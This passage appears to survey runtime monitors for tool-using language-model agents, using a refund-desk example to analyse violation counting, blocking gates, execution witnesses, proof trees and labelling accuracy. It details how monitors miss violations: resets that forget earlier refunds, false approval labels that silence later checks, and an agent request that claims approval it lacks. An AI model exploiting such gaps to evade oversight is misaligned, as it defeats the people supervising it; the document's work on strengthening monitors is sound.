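A rule name and a step number show which requirement the system can no longer meet and when that became certain, but not why. The duplicate refund at step 5 might have occurred because the payment tool timed out after paying and the assistant tried again, or because the surrounding software dropped the first refund from the model's context. If the labels are the same in both cases, the monitor gives the same verdict and the same residual formula, so an engineer has to look elsewhere in the log to tell the two causes apart.

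The reported step can also come later than the mistake. If the agent in the cooking game takes the knife without needing it, the monitor reports a violation four steps later, when the agent may be doing something harmless.

One mistake can break several rules at once. Alamdari and colleagues test agents on a delivery task in which trucks have four loading areas. One rule allows loading only in area 1, a second only in areas 1 and 2, and a third only in areas 1 to 3. An agent that puts one package in area 4 breaks all three. Counting violated rules would therefore overstate the number of mistakes.

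Blame also depends on things such as whether the agent could have complied and whether it should have. Once the customer has closed the account with a confirmation still due, the assistant will break rule C or rule D whatever it does, so the fault lies with whoever wrote the rules. In other cases, the agent could comply but has a good reason not to. In their paper on coloured automata, Maggi and colleagues give the example of a hospital specialist who departs from procedure to save lives, and they note that the rules may be inadequate or incomplete.

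### After the first violation

If all the rules share one formula or one uncoloured automaton, the monitor can find nothing new after the first violation. If the rules are separate, the monitor can still check the ones that haven't been broken. Suppose the investor in the earlier example receives more money after the high yield and the case then ends. A monitor that ignores the two broken rules can still report that the investor failed to invest the new money.

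Ignoring a broken rule means that the monitor cannot count repeated violations of it. TRAC with Reset, the variant that restores the original formula after each final verdict, is meant to allow this. Alamdari and colleagues describe the reset as one of the recovery strategies that Maggi and colleagues proposed. But the count can be wrong, as rule B shows if the refund session continues and the assistant issues a third refund at step 7:

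| Step | What holds | Rule B after progression | Verdict | Formula for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | refund | □¬refund ∧ B | open | □¬refund ∧ B |
| 4 | nothing | □¬refund ∧ B | open | □¬refund ∧ B |
| 5 | refund | False | violated | B |
| 6 | nothing | B | open | B |
| 7 | refund | □¬refund ∧ B | open | □¬refund ∧ B |

The second and third refunds both exceed the limit of one, but the monitor reports only one violation. In general, for n refunds, the monitor reports n/2 violations, rounded down, instead of n − 1. For ten refunds, it would report five violations instead of nine.

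The monitor could be repaired by restoring the formula from just before the violation. For rule B, that formula is □¬refund ∧ B, so the monitor would correctly flag every further refund. The same repair would fail for a deadline. If the assistant missed the last permitted step for a confirmation, the restored formula would require one at the next step, and the monitor would report a new violation at every step until a confirmation arrived. A designer therefore has to decide for each rule what counts as a second violation.

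The miscount could affect the experiments of Alamdari and colleagues, who use TRAC with Reset and perfect labels to produce the answer key. In the delivery task, 12 of the 27 rules allow the agent to load a particular package at most once. If the relevant proposition is true only at the step of loading, a third loading would be compliant according to the answer key, and a language-model judge that flagged it would be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

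### Blocked attempts and completed effects

Resets are more dangerous when a monitor can block actions. Suppose the monitor checks each refund request against rule B before the payment goes through. At step 5 it blocks the second refund and resets. If the assistant repeats the request at step 6, the monitor has no record of the refund at step 3 and lets the payment through.

In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) raises this objection in general terms, arguing that a reset after each rejection can erase approvals, revocations and other history that later decisions need. The paper presents AgenticRV, an architecture for connecting different monitors to the same agent. Its main example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may carry out a repair only if it has received an approval within the last six monitoring steps and saved a checkpoint within the last three.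 Under the same formula, the agent may not send a report that contains a secret. If the monitor reset after blocking such a report, it would lose its record of the approval and reject a legitimate repair.

Leaving the monitor in its violated state causes a different problem. If the system blocks every action while any rule is violated, the blocked refund at step 5 also prevents the assistant from sending the required confirmation of the first refund. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour and notes that it doesn't show that the later requests are unsafe.

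Ferrando's solution distinguishes an attempt from its effect. The audit record includes a blocked request because the agent made it, but the sequence of completed effects does not. Before each action, a recoverable gate checks whether the completed effects so far, followed by the proposed action, would still satisfy the rule. At step 5, the completed effects include one refund, so the gate rejects another. The rejection leaves the sequence unchanged, so a repeated request at step 6 fails for the same reason, and a confirmation passes.

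Whether the assistant broke rule B therefore depends on what the proposition *refund* means. If it means that the assistant requested a refund, the assistant broke the rule at step 5. If it means that a refund went through, the gate prevented the violation. A supervisor needs both the record of attempts, which shows that the assistant tried to pay twice, and the record of effects, which shows that the customer received one payment.

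Ferrando tested the gate on seven sequences containing 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. The experiment combined the temporal monitor with another that checked the text and destination of reports. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe requests, and they allowed a harmless report after rejecting one that contained a secret. Because Ferrando wrote the action sequences by hand, the results show that the gate can recover after a rejection, but not how well it would work if a language model chose the actions.

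ContrAgent similarly removes a rejected call from the trace it monitors. Ferrando warns that erasing rejected attempts is not always enough, particularly for rules that depend on time. In AgenticRV's example, rejected attempts count as monitoring steps, so erasing them would make an old approval look more recent.

The gate must also handle requests one at a time. If two refund requests arrive together and the gate checks both against a history with no refunds, it will approve both. Ferrando's proof that the gate prevents violations therefore assumes that each decision takes account of every effect completed before it. The proof also assumes that no effect can bypass the gate.

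## What the execution witness contains and what it proves

A monitor that reports a breach of rule B at step 5 may be wrong, perhaps because of a bug or a lost message. TRAC therefore attaches an execution witness to each verdict, so that an engineer or auditor can inspect the steps behind it. Alamdari and colleagues describe the witness as a concrete explanation of how the system's behaviour led to the outcome. That description is accurate for the duplicate refund but incomplete for a refund that nobody approved, because the witness shows the refund without showing that approval was missing.

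### What TRAC records

The witness starts empty. After each step t, TRAC compares the new residual formula with the previous one. If they differ, it adds the entry

(t, iₜ, oₜ, Sₜ, ψₜ)

where iₜ is the input, oₜ the output, Sₜ the set of propositions from the labelling function and ψₜ the new residual formula. A step that leaves the formula unchanged gets no entry.

For rule B ("at most one refund"), the refund session produces two entries. Each entry also contains the input and output at its step, which the table omits.

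| Step | Labels | Residual formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | refund | □¬refund ∧ B |
| 5 | refund | False |

Any session with refunds at steps 3 and 5 breaks rule B, whatever happened at steps 1, 2 and 4. The witness is therefore sufficient, meaning that every trace that matches it on the recorded steps has the same verdict. An auditor can confirm the violation by checking only the two labels.

A second program can also check the calculation. It progresses B through {refund} and compares the result with the first recorded residual, then progresses that residual through {refund} and obtains False. It can skip steps 1, 2 and 4 because, according to the monitor, they left the formula unchanged.

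### A refund with no approval before it

Now suppose that nobody approves anything and the assistant issues a refund at step 3. At steps 1 and 2, progression of rule A ("no refund until approval") gives

prg(A, ∅) = False ∨ (True ∧ A) = A

so TRAC adds no entry. At step 3 it gives

prg(A, {refund}) = False ∨ (False ∧ A) = False

and the witness consists of one entry, (3, i₃, o₃, {refund}, False).

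Under the algorithm as written, the entry records a refund at step 3 and, because *approve* is missing from the labels, no approval at that step. It contains nothing about steps 1 and 2. A session with an approval at step 2 and the same refund at step 3 obeys rule A, so the recorded step is compatible with both a breach and compliance. The "False" in the entry is the monitor's output and adds no evidence.

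The witness passes the replay check because progressing A through {refund} gives False, but the check assumes that the omitted steps left the formula unchanged, so it doesn't show that there was no approval at step 2. Someone who trusts the monitor can infer this, since an approval at that step would have turned the formula into True. An auditor who suspects that the monitor lost step 2 can't make that inference.

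TRAC with Reset can produce a misleading witness. When it restores rule A after the approval at step 2 of the original session, it also empties the witness. It then wrongly reports the refund at step 3 as a violation, with step 3 alone as the witness. A refund that nobody approved would produce the same witness. The approval appears only in the report the monitor issued at step 2, so an auditor who kept only the violation report would see no record of it.

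Favourable verdicts have the same weakness. Base TRAC reports that rule A is satisfied at step 2 and gives step 2 as the witness. A refund at step 1 would have broken the rule, but the witness has no entry for step 1.

A breach of B consists of two events, while a breach of A includes the absence of an event. Many practical rules are like A, such as the ban on processing transactions above $10,000 without human authorisation that Alamdari and colleagues give as an example. The simplest repair is to store the labels of every step, including steps that leave the formula unchanged. The labels are only a few true-or-false values, so they take far less space than the messages.

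### Entries that carry no evidence

The witness can also contain too much, depending on how far the implementation simplifies formulas. TRAC adds an entry when two formulas differ, but the algorithm doesn't specify how to compare them, and its progression rules include no simplification. In a worked example, Alamdari and colleagues progress a formula and then note that the result is equivalent to a shorter one. An implementation needs at least some simplification, because otherwise rule A would end as "False ∨ (False ∧ A)" and the monitor would not recognise this as False.

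If the program evaluates constants to reach a verdict but compares the unsimplified formulas when it updates the witness, it can record steps at which nothing relevant happened. At step 4 of the refund session, for example, ◇confirm becomes False ∨ ◇confirm. The two formulas mean the same thing but differ as text, so the program records the step. Removing the constants would prevent this, but a program that merged only adjacent duplicates would still add an unnecessary entry after the second refund, when rule C's residual would be ◇confirm ∧ (◇confirm ∧ C) although the obligations had not changed.

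By accident, the crudest version repairs the missing-approval case. It records steps 1 and 2 because it records every step.

Even perfect simplification wouldn't make the witness minimal. Under the end-of-session version of rule C, the session may not end while a refund is unconfirmed. Suppose the assistant issues a refund at step 1, confirms it at step 2, and issues another at step 3, and the session ends at step 4. The formula changes at every step, so the witness includes the first refund and its confirmation, although neither has any bearing on the breach. If fifty refunds had been issued and confirmed before the breach, the witness would contain a hundred irrelevant entries.

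### Informative bad prefixes

A similar problem arises when a model checker returns an error trace, because the user has to see why the trace is an error. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2001) call a bad prefix informative if it contains the whole explanation of the error.

Their definition starts from the negation of the rule, which describes a breach, and attaches a list of formulas to each step. The list for step 1 must contain the negated rule. Every formula on a list then needs support:

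- A proposition, or its negation, must agree with the labels at that step.
- "φ and ψ" needs both parts on the same list, and "φ or ψ" needs one of them.
- "Next φ" needs φ on the following list.
- "φ until ψ" needs either ψ on the same list, or φ on the same list and the whole formula on the following one.

A similar condition covers "release", the dual of "until". Finally, the list after the last step must be empty, so nothing in the explanation depends on the future.

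For rule A, the negation is N = ¬approve U (refund ∧ ¬approve), or "no approval until a step that has a refund and no approval". In the missing-approval case, the lists are:

| Step | Labels | List |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | N, ¬approve |
| 2 | none | N, ¬approve |
| 3 | refund | N, refund ∧ ¬approve, refund, ¬approve |
| 4 | not yet observed | empty |

The lists for steps 1 and 2 contain ¬approve, which is the evidence missing from TRAC's witness. If an approval had come at step 2, nothing could support N there, and the construction would fail. For rule B, the lists depend on only two labels, the refunds at steps 3 and 5, so the definition requires no more evidence than TRAC already records.

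Kupferman and Vardi show that a program can test whether a prefix is informative by working backwards from its last step, in time proportional to the prefix's length times the formula's length. A monitor that has kept the labels could therefore run the test once, when it detects a violation.

Some bad prefixes are not informative. Suppose the desk has two conflicting rules for a refund without an approval in the same step. One requires a notice to the supervisor at the next step, and the other forbids it. If a monitor checks the rules jointly, the refund already completes a bad prefix, because no next step can satisfy both. But explaining the violation requires an inference as well as the recorded events. The prefix becomes informative one step later, because the record then shows whether the notice was sent.

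Kupferman and Vardi call a safety rule *intentionally safe* if all its bad prefixes are informative, and *accidentally safe* if some are not but every violating run eventually has an informative one. If a violating run can continue forever without an informative prefix, the rule is *pathologically safe*. They don't expect to see the last two kinds often, because such formulas contain redundancy. As with the formulas that progression cannot settle, this argument is more convincing for a single rule than for several rules joined together.

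### Proof trees as verdicts

Even with a complete trace, an engineer still has to work out why it breaks the rule. Francalanza and Cini (2020), in *Computer Says No*, point out that the monitor must already have done this reasoning to reach its verdict. They propose that it return the reasoning as a formal proof. Their proof system for LTL has separate rules for proving that a trace satisfies a formula and that it violates one. Two of the rules cover violations of "φ until ψ":

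- If neither φ nor ψ holds now, the formula is violated.
- If ψ does not hold now, and the rest of the trace violates "φ until ψ", the formula is violated.

Rule A uses weak until, but ordinary until has the same bad prefixes here, so these proof rules apply. At step 3, the assistant issues a refund and there is no approval, which proves a violation from step 3 onward. To carry this result back to step 2 and then to step 1, the proof must show that neither step had an approval. The proof cannot be finished without the facts that TRAC omits.

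Francalanza and Cini prove that their system is sound, meaning that if a violation proof exists for a finite trace, no continuation of that trace can satisfy the formula. The system is also incomplete, so some traces that already rule out satisfying the formula have no proof until more steps arrive.

Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, built a monitor that returns proof trees during the run. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the temporal operators. Their monitor gives a separate verdict for every step, so the past-time version of rule A becomes simply "refund → once approve". Its proof tree for the missing approval is:

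- "refund → once approve" fails at step 3, because
  - a refund occurs at step 3, and
  - "once approve" fails at step 3, because
    - there is no approval at step 1,
    - there is no approval at step 2, and
    - there is no approval at step 3.

The tree has six nodes. If the refund came at step 1,000, the tree would have 1,003, because each step without an approval needs its own node. Rule B, which forbids duplicate refunds, has the past-time form "refund → ¬previously once refund". The tree for its violation has six nodes however long the session was, because one earlier refund is enough to prove the violation.

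A time limit makes it easier to prove that something did not happen. If an approval is valid for only six steps, the proof needs to cover only those six.

The proof trees follow the meaning of each operator. Francalanza and Cini's system instead unrolls "until" one step at a time, so a long wait produces a deeply nested proof. Lima and colleagues argue that such proofs are harder to follow because users don't think about the operators that way.

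The monitor can produce trees online, but for a past-time operator such as "since", it must store partial proofs that might become part of a later verdict. If the operator has no time limit, the stored proofs can grow as the session continues. Rules about the future also delay the output. If confirmations have a limit of two steps, the monitor may have to wait until step 5 to explain what happened to a refund at step 3. The method requires an upper limit on every "until" about the future, so it can't handle the original rule C, which has no deadline.

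### Checking the proof with another program

A proof tree lets an auditor verify a single verdict without trusting the monitor. Lima and colleagues provide a checker that takes the trace, the rule and the tree, and tests whether each node follows from the nodes below it and whether the lowest nodes match the trace. They proved the checker correct in Isabelle, a system for machine-checked mathematics. The monitor itself, about 4,000 lines of code, has not been proved correct. A user can turn on the checker for every verdict, but this makes the run slower.

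A separate checker is useful because a published argument for a monitoring algorithm can contain mistakes that its authors and reviewers miss. Lima and colleagues developed their method from an offline algorithm that Basin, Bhatt and Traytel published in 2018. Simon Yuan, who later worked on the online monitor, found a flaw in the claim that the 2018 algorithm was correct and had to restrict what it could optimise.

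The checker still needs the trace. Someone with only the tree can confirm that the reasoning is valid but can't verify the lowest nodes. The checker also can't detect a wrong label, because it compares the tree with the labels, not with the original messages.

### Minimal and causal explanations

A violation often has several valid proofs, and the monitor from Lima and colleagues returns one with the fewest nodes. Minimizing nodes is a stronger requirement than removing unnecessary facts. Suppose refunds need an approval with no suspension of refunds since then, written refund → (¬suspend since approve). A log of 1,000 steps has a suspension at step 998, a refund at step 1,000 and no approval anywhere. One proof lists the refund and the absence of an approval at all 1,000 steps. Another lists the refund, the suspension, and the absence of an approval at steps 998 to 1,000, because the suspension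 cancels any earlier approval. Neither proof contains an unnecessary fact, but the first has 1,003 nodes and the second has 8.

A smallest proof gives one sufficient reason and may leave out others. Suppose a refund requires both a manager's approval and an identity check, and the assistant obtained neither. A proof needs to cite only one omission, and the proof is the same size whichever it cites. Lima and colleagues' example includes such a tie. An engineer who read the proof about the missing approval might fix only that and find that the next refund still breaks the rule.

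A causal explanation instead identifies the facts that made a difference to the verdict. The simplest test is to change one label, rerun the rule and check whether the violation disappears. In the original missing-approval case, four facts pass this test: the refund at step 3 and the absence of an approval at each of steps 1, 2 and 3. The proof tree contains exactly these four facts.

The simple test, which changes one value in the log at a time, fails when two requirements are missing. Adding only the approval or only the identity check leaves the other missing, so the violation remains and only the refund counts as a cause. Theories of causation usually fix this by allowing other changes first. Once the identity check is in place, adding the approval removes the violation, and the same is true in reverse. Both omissions then count as causes, which is more useful to the engineer than a smallest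 proof but takes much more computation. For a log with n steps and k propositions, the simple test alone needs nk reruns, and the number of possible combinations of changes grows exponentially.

These are causes of the verdict, not of the model's behaviour. The test also treats all omissions alike, so the missing approval at step 1, before the customer had asked for a refund, counts as much as the one at step 3.

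### Which order, which payee

Because propositions carry no data, an approval for order 17 at step 2 would let the assistant issue a refund for order 18 at step 3 without breaking rule A. First-order temporal logic can express the intended rule:

□∀x (refund(x) → once approve(x))

A refund for any order x requires an earlier or simultaneous approval for the same order. To find violations, a monitor can look for values of x that satisfy the rule's negation, refund(x) ∧ ¬once approve(x). In this session it would return x = 18 at step 3.

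MonPoly works on formulas of this kind. In *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu present it as a program for finding all policy violations, either online or in stored logs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied it to recorded runs of language-model agents in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Some of their rules depend on who receives a transfer or message, which the researchers take from the arguments of the tool call.

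The simpler rules include a real instance of the missing-approval case. STAC is a collection of 483 recorded attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually. In chain 395, the agent confirms a deletion and then carries it out. The event stream contains an approval followed by a destructive action, both with the value 395, so MonPoly reports nothing. Chain 0 reduces to a single data export, with no approval anywhere in the log, and MonPoly reports a violation. The reported value identifies the chain, but a reader has to check the log to confirm that the approval is missing.

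Kekatos and colleagues checked MonPoly's results by running two other monitors. VeriMon, a formally verified version of MonPoly's core, and DejaVu, which a different group developed, flagged the same 347 of the 483 chains as MonPoly. This is good evidence that MonPoly evaluated the rules correctly, but it doesn't establish that an approval was really missing, because many of the logs seldom record approvals.

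A data value identifies which item broke the rule, but not why. In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel add a proof tree to each value that the monitor returns. They describe their tool separately in *WhyMon*. It has a graphical interface for exploring the trees and a formally verified checker. For order 18, the tree would contain the refund at step 3 and the absence of an approval *for order 18* at every step up to then. The approval for order 17 would not count as an approval for order 18.

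### Choosing what to store

The kinds of evidence differ in what they establish and what they cost during a run:

| Evidence | Sufficient for the verdict? | Minimal? | Can another program check it? | Cost online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC's witness | for a duplicate refund, but not for a missing approval | no | only the recorded steps | one comparison per step |
| Labels of every step | yes | no | yes, by running any suitable monitor | one set of labels per step |
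| Lists from Kupferman and Vardi | yes | not necessarily | yes | stored labels, and one backward pass after a violation |
| Smallest proof tree from Lima and colleagues | yes | yes, in number of nodes | yes, with a verified checker | partial proofs in memory, and delays for rules about the future |
| Facts that pass the simple causal test | not always | not necessarily | yes, by changing labels and rerunning | one rerun per label |
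| Data values alone | no | does not apply | yes, by rerunning on the full log | part of the monitor's normal output |

A monitor doesn't have to produce the strongest evidence at every step. The refund desk could run TRAC as it stands, store every step's labels, and build a proof tree only when a rule fails, so only the few sessions that need an explanation would require extra work. Storing only TRAC's witness would save some space, but nobody could later reconstruct the missing half of a rule A violation.

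### Evidence for a rule that is still open

A proof of violation shows that every continuation would break the rule, and a proof of satisfaction shows that every continuation would satisfy it. The verdict "open" needs different evidence because it means that some continuations would satisfy the rule and others would break it. TRAC provides no such evidence, and because it is incomplete, it sometimes reports "open" when the outcome is already settled.

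After step 5 of the refund session, the assistant has issued two refunds and sent no confirmation, and the session is still running. For rule C ("every refund is eventually confirmed"), TRAC's witness has one entry, for step 3, with the residual ◇confirm ∧ C. This entry identifies the first refund as the source of the obligation. The second refund adds no entry because its obligation merges with the first. A supervisor who relies on the witness would therefore learn of only one of the two unconfirmed refunds.

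Francalanza and Cini distinguish a proof attempt that is unfinished because the trace has run out from one that has failed permanently. In their example, a traffic light must stay green until it turns orange. After two green signals, the attempt to prove the rule satisfied is unfinished, because the next signal could be orange. If the light goes from green to orange, the attempt to prove a violation has failed, whatever signals follow. Their algorithm discards failed attempts and keeps what remains to be proved in unfinished ones, so it can continue when the next step arrives.

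After step 5, an unfinished proof that rule C is violated would contain the refund at step 3, the absence of a confirmation at steps 3 to 5, and the remaining obligation to show that none ever comes. A similar proof would start from the refund at step 5. The algorithm keeps only the remaining obligation, so a monitor would also have to store the completed parts for a supervisor to see which refunds are awaiting confirmation.

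To prove that the rule is open, a monitor could return two possible futures, one that satisfies the rule and one that breaks it. For rule C, the first could have a confirmation at step 6 and no relevant events afterward, and the second could have no relevant events at all. Each is an infinite trace, but a finite beginning and a repeating loop describe it completely. Kupferman and Vardi note that a program can check an LTL formula on such a trace in linear time, and the 2018 algorithm by Basin, Bhatt and Traytel produces proofs for these traces.

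Finding the two futures is harder than checking them, because it requires the computationally intensive satisfiability search that TRAC omits. The search would also expose TRAC's mistakes. For example, TRAC can report ◇p ∧ □¬p as open forever, but no future satisfies this formula, so the monitor could not produce the pair.

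## Whether the recorded facts are true: labels and logs

A witness can pass every logical check and still describe a violation that never happened, because those checks don't test whether its labels are true. Suppose the payment tool returns an error at step 3, but the assistant tells the customer "I've refunded your order". If the labelling function relies on that message, it labels step 3 *refund*, and the real refund at step 5 looks like a duplicate. Rule B ("at most one refund") then fails, and the witness lists steps 3 and 5. A verified proof checker would still accept this witness. TRAC's soundness theorem excludes such cases by assuming perfect labels, but in practice the labels depend on what the log contains.

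### Labels from code

ContrAgent computes its labels with fixed tests. Xiao and colleagues define each proposition as a function of the session state, the current action and a parameter, so the same log always produces the same labels. Some tests check a discrete condition, such as *Call*, which is true when the agent calls a given tool, and *ArgHas*, which is true when an argument of the call matches a text pattern. Others compare a number with a limit, using *Cnt* to count the calls to a tool so far or *Num* to read a numerical argument. In one example, the refund limit is $42 and the agent proposes a refund of $50. *Call(refund)* is true and *Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42* is false, so the contract fails before the refund is issued.

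With a counter, rule B shortens to □(*Cnt(refund)* ≤ 1). This version would also raise the false alarm described above, because it counts every call, even one that returns an error, whereas rule B is meant to limit payments. The designer could add *OutHas*, which checks the tool's result, but the result arrives only after the tool has run, too late to block the payment.

Fixed tests also can't account for meaning. ContrAgent can search messages for a pattern, but a search for "approve" matches both "I can't approve this" and "I approve". Other facts are not in the log. When Xiao and colleagues wrote rules for τ²-bench, a collection of customer-service conversations with written policies, they kept the 37 rules that a program can check using tool names, arguments and call order, and left out rules that need facts from the company's database. At the refund desk, a rule about the return period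 would probably be left out for this reason.

A fixed test can also be wrong in the same way every time. Kekatos and colleagues labelled tool calls by searching the tools' names for keywords. Their approval keywords at first included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matches "slack". As a result, 595 calls that added people to a Slack workspace or removed them counted as approvals, and each one hid every later violation in its run. After they corrected the list, the share of successful attacks they detected in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. An advantage of using code is that this one correction fixed all 595 labels.

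### Labels from a language model

A language model can recognise "yes, go ahead" as an approval. In the TRAC experiments, the labelling model receives the text of a step and a list of propositions, and judges whether the action satisfies them. Alamdari and colleagues compared six models' answers with labels that a program computed from the true state of the environment. They used the delivery task (IPC-Trucks), the cooking game (TextWorld) and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation in which the agent had to take a measurement with a thermometer.

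| Labelling model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Alamdari and colleagues conclude that language models are very effective labellers, which is fair for two of the environments. On the delivery task, however, more than one label in five is wrong. Model size makes almost no difference there, which suggests a cause that all six models share. The cause may be the prompt, which asks about the current action. Several delivery rules depend on whether an area of the truck is free, which is determined by earlier actions. If so, newer models would not help much, although all six models date from 2024 and 2025.

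An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a labeller misses events or reports ones that didn't happen. In a session of 100 steps with one approval, a labeller that never reports *approve* is right about that proposition on 99% of the steps, yet it would make every properly approved refund look like a violation.

Small error rates add up over a session. If each label is correct with probability 0.98 and the errors are independent, the probability that 100 labels are all correct is

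0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The refund session has three propositions and six steps, so it needs 18 labels. All 18 are correct about 70% of the time. A 34-step session with three propositions needs 102 labels. At the delivery task's accuracy of 0.78, even ten labels are all correct only 8% of the time. To have a 95% chance of getting 100 labels all correct, the labeller would need an accuracy of about 99.95%.

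These figures overstate how often verdicts are wrong, because many wrong labels don't change the verdict. Once rule A ("no refund until approval") has become True, no later label can affect it. So at least 13% of such sessions have correct verdicts. The errors are also probably not independent. A model that mislabels a phrase once will tend to mislabel it again, which concentrates the errors in fewer sessions. But if managers at the refund desk normally use that phrase to give approval, the errors could still affect many sessions.

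### Which mistakes a reviewer can find

A false alarm comes with a witness, and a reviewer who reads it can reject it. A missed violation normally produces no alarm and so nothing to review. The position is slightly more complicated for TRAC, whose witness leaves out steps that did not change the formula:

| Labelling mistake | Result | What the witness contains |
|---|---|---|
| reports a refund that did not happen (rule B) | false alarm | the mislabelled message |
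| overlooks an approval (rule A) | false alarm | only the refund, correctly labelled |
| overlooks the second refund (rule B) | missed violation | only the first refund |
| reports an approval that nobody gave (rule A) | missed violation, with the verdict "satisfied" | the mislabelled message |

In the first case, the reviewer reads the message, sees that no money moved, and dismisses the alarm. In the second, the only recorded step is labelled correctly, so the reviewer has to search the rest of the log for the approval that the labeller missed. The last case is the most serious. A false approval permanently satisfies rule A, so the monitor ignores every later refund in the session. The witness contains the mistake, but few people would check a favourable verdict.

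A company that reviews only its alarms learns how often the monitor is wrong when it reports a violation, but not how many violations it misses. To find those, someone has to relabel by hand a random sample of the sessions without alarms. If 300 such sessions contain no missed violation, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of all sessions without alarms contain one.

A second, independent check on the same fact can catch some of these errors. In one test sequence that Ferrando wrote for AgenticRV, the application wrongly labels a report that contains a secret as harmless. The temporal monitor receives only the label and lets the report through. A second monitor searches the report's text and blocks the report.

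### Leaving a doubtful label open

Alamdari and colleagues allow labelling functions to return scores, but progression accepts only true or false. Someone therefore has to choose a cut-off, and the monitor then treats uncertain labels the same as certain ones.

In work on sensors, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez proposed an alternative in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022): the monitor keeps an unknown value as a symbol and calculates with it. In their example, the sum of a processor's last three load readings must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but must lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. After the fourth reading, a monitor that tracks only ranges calculates a sum between 12 and 20, so it can't tell whether the rule is broken. If the monitor instead represents the missing reading as *x*, then *x* cancels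 out, because the sum no longer includes the first reading. The total is 16, which breaks the rule.

The same idea would work for residual formulas. Suppose the message at step 2 may or may not be an approval, and let *a* stand for the unknown answer. Rule A then progresses as follows:

- after step 2, the residual is *a* ∨ A;
- after the refund at step 3, it is *a*.

The verdict now depends on one message, and the monitor can ask a person to read it.

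Known relations between doubtful labels can let a monitor decide a rule without resolving each label. Suppose the payment ledger shows exactly one refund during steps 3 and 4 but not at which step, and the assistant definitely issues another at step 5. A monitor that used the ledger would report a violation of rule B, because the total is two refunds either way, whereas one that only marked the labels for steps 3 and 4 "unknown" would have to leave the rule undecided.

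Kallwies and colleagues prove that for true-or-false values this method can keep full precision without using more memory as the trace grows. The same holds for linear arithmetic on real numbers, but not for specifications that mix the two. A designer who uses a language model still has to decide which labels count as doubtful, because the method needs the list of unknowns as input.

Some recent agent monitors use probabilities instead. Xiao and colleagues mention ShieldAgent (2025), which turns policy documents into probabilistic rules, and ABC (2026), which enforces contracts under a probabilistic definition of satisfaction. An overall probability of violation can help rank cases for review, but a reviewer can't tell from it alone which message to reread.

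### What the monitor can see

Perfect labels are still not enough if they omit a fact that the rule depends on. Ferrando gives an exact condition. Let obs(τ) be what reaches the monitor from a history τ after the system has selected and converted the events, and let b(τ) be the correct answer for that history. The view is sufficient if, for any two histories τ and τ′ that can occur,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

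If two histories look the same but need different answers, no monitor that uses only this view can be exact, because it must give both the same answer. Conversely, if the condition holds, all histories with the same view share one correct answer, so some function of the view returns it. The condition shows whether the view contains enough information, but not how to build that function.

The refund desk's view fails this test if its labels omit the order number. A session with an approval for order 17 then looks the same whether the refund that follows is for order 17 or order 18, although only the refund for order 17 should pass.

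Ferrando tested a case of this kind with an agent that reports on computer incidents. Each report needs an approval for the same incident. Seven scripted sequences contained eight requests to send a report, and the test varied what the temporal monitor could see:

| View of the temporal monitor | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| approvals and reports, each with its incident | 0 | 0 |
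| the same events without the incident | 1 | 0 |
| reports only | 0 | 2 |

One monitor had no information about which incident each event belonged to, so it let an approval for one incident cover a report on another. Another had no information about approvals and blocked everything, including both legitimate reports. Blocking in cases of doubt is safe, but it doesn't distinguish legitimate reports from the rest.

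Whether a view is sufficient also depends on what it is used to check. A gate checks only whether the next action would break the rule, so it may need less information than a monitor that distinguishes "satisfied" from "open". Filtering out routine steps can also make a view insufficient if the rule counts steps, as AgenticRV's limit on the age of an approval does.

The condition also assumes that the observations are true, so the designer has to decide what counts as evidence. Ferrando's monitor accepts only a completed approval step as evidence of approval. In one of the sequences, the request to send a report includes a statement that someone has approved it. The monitor ignores this statement, since a model's saying it has permission is not evidence that anyone gave it.

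### What recorded agent runs contain

Kekatos and colleagues examined how much of this information existing logs provide. They replayed recorded runs from three public collections without running any agent. AgentDojo contains runs of agents doing banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, some under attack and some not. The 483 chains in STAC are all attacks. R-Judge contains 571 agent records that its creators marked safe or unsafe.

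The researchers wrote five general rules, each with the same form as rule A. An agent needs an earlier approval before it deletes something, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out, or changes a device or a configuration. The results were:

| Collection | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Normal or safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, runs by GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
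| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Kekatos and colleagues write in their abstract that MonPoly replayed all three collections, but in their method section they describe an export to MonPoly only for STAC and for some additional device-control rules.

In AgentDojo, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. This timing would be useful for prevention if the alarms were more selective, but the rules also flagged 29.3% of normal runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the rules to sort runs for human review, not to block actions. The false alarm rate comes from a small sample of normal runs, and its 95% interval is 22.0% to 37.8%.

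Keyword labels cause some of the error. The researchers labelled 54 tool names by hand, and the keywords gave the right class for 47 of them. Across three alternative ways of classifying the tools, the AgentDojo detection rate ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, but the more sensitive versions also flagged 43.9% of normal runs.

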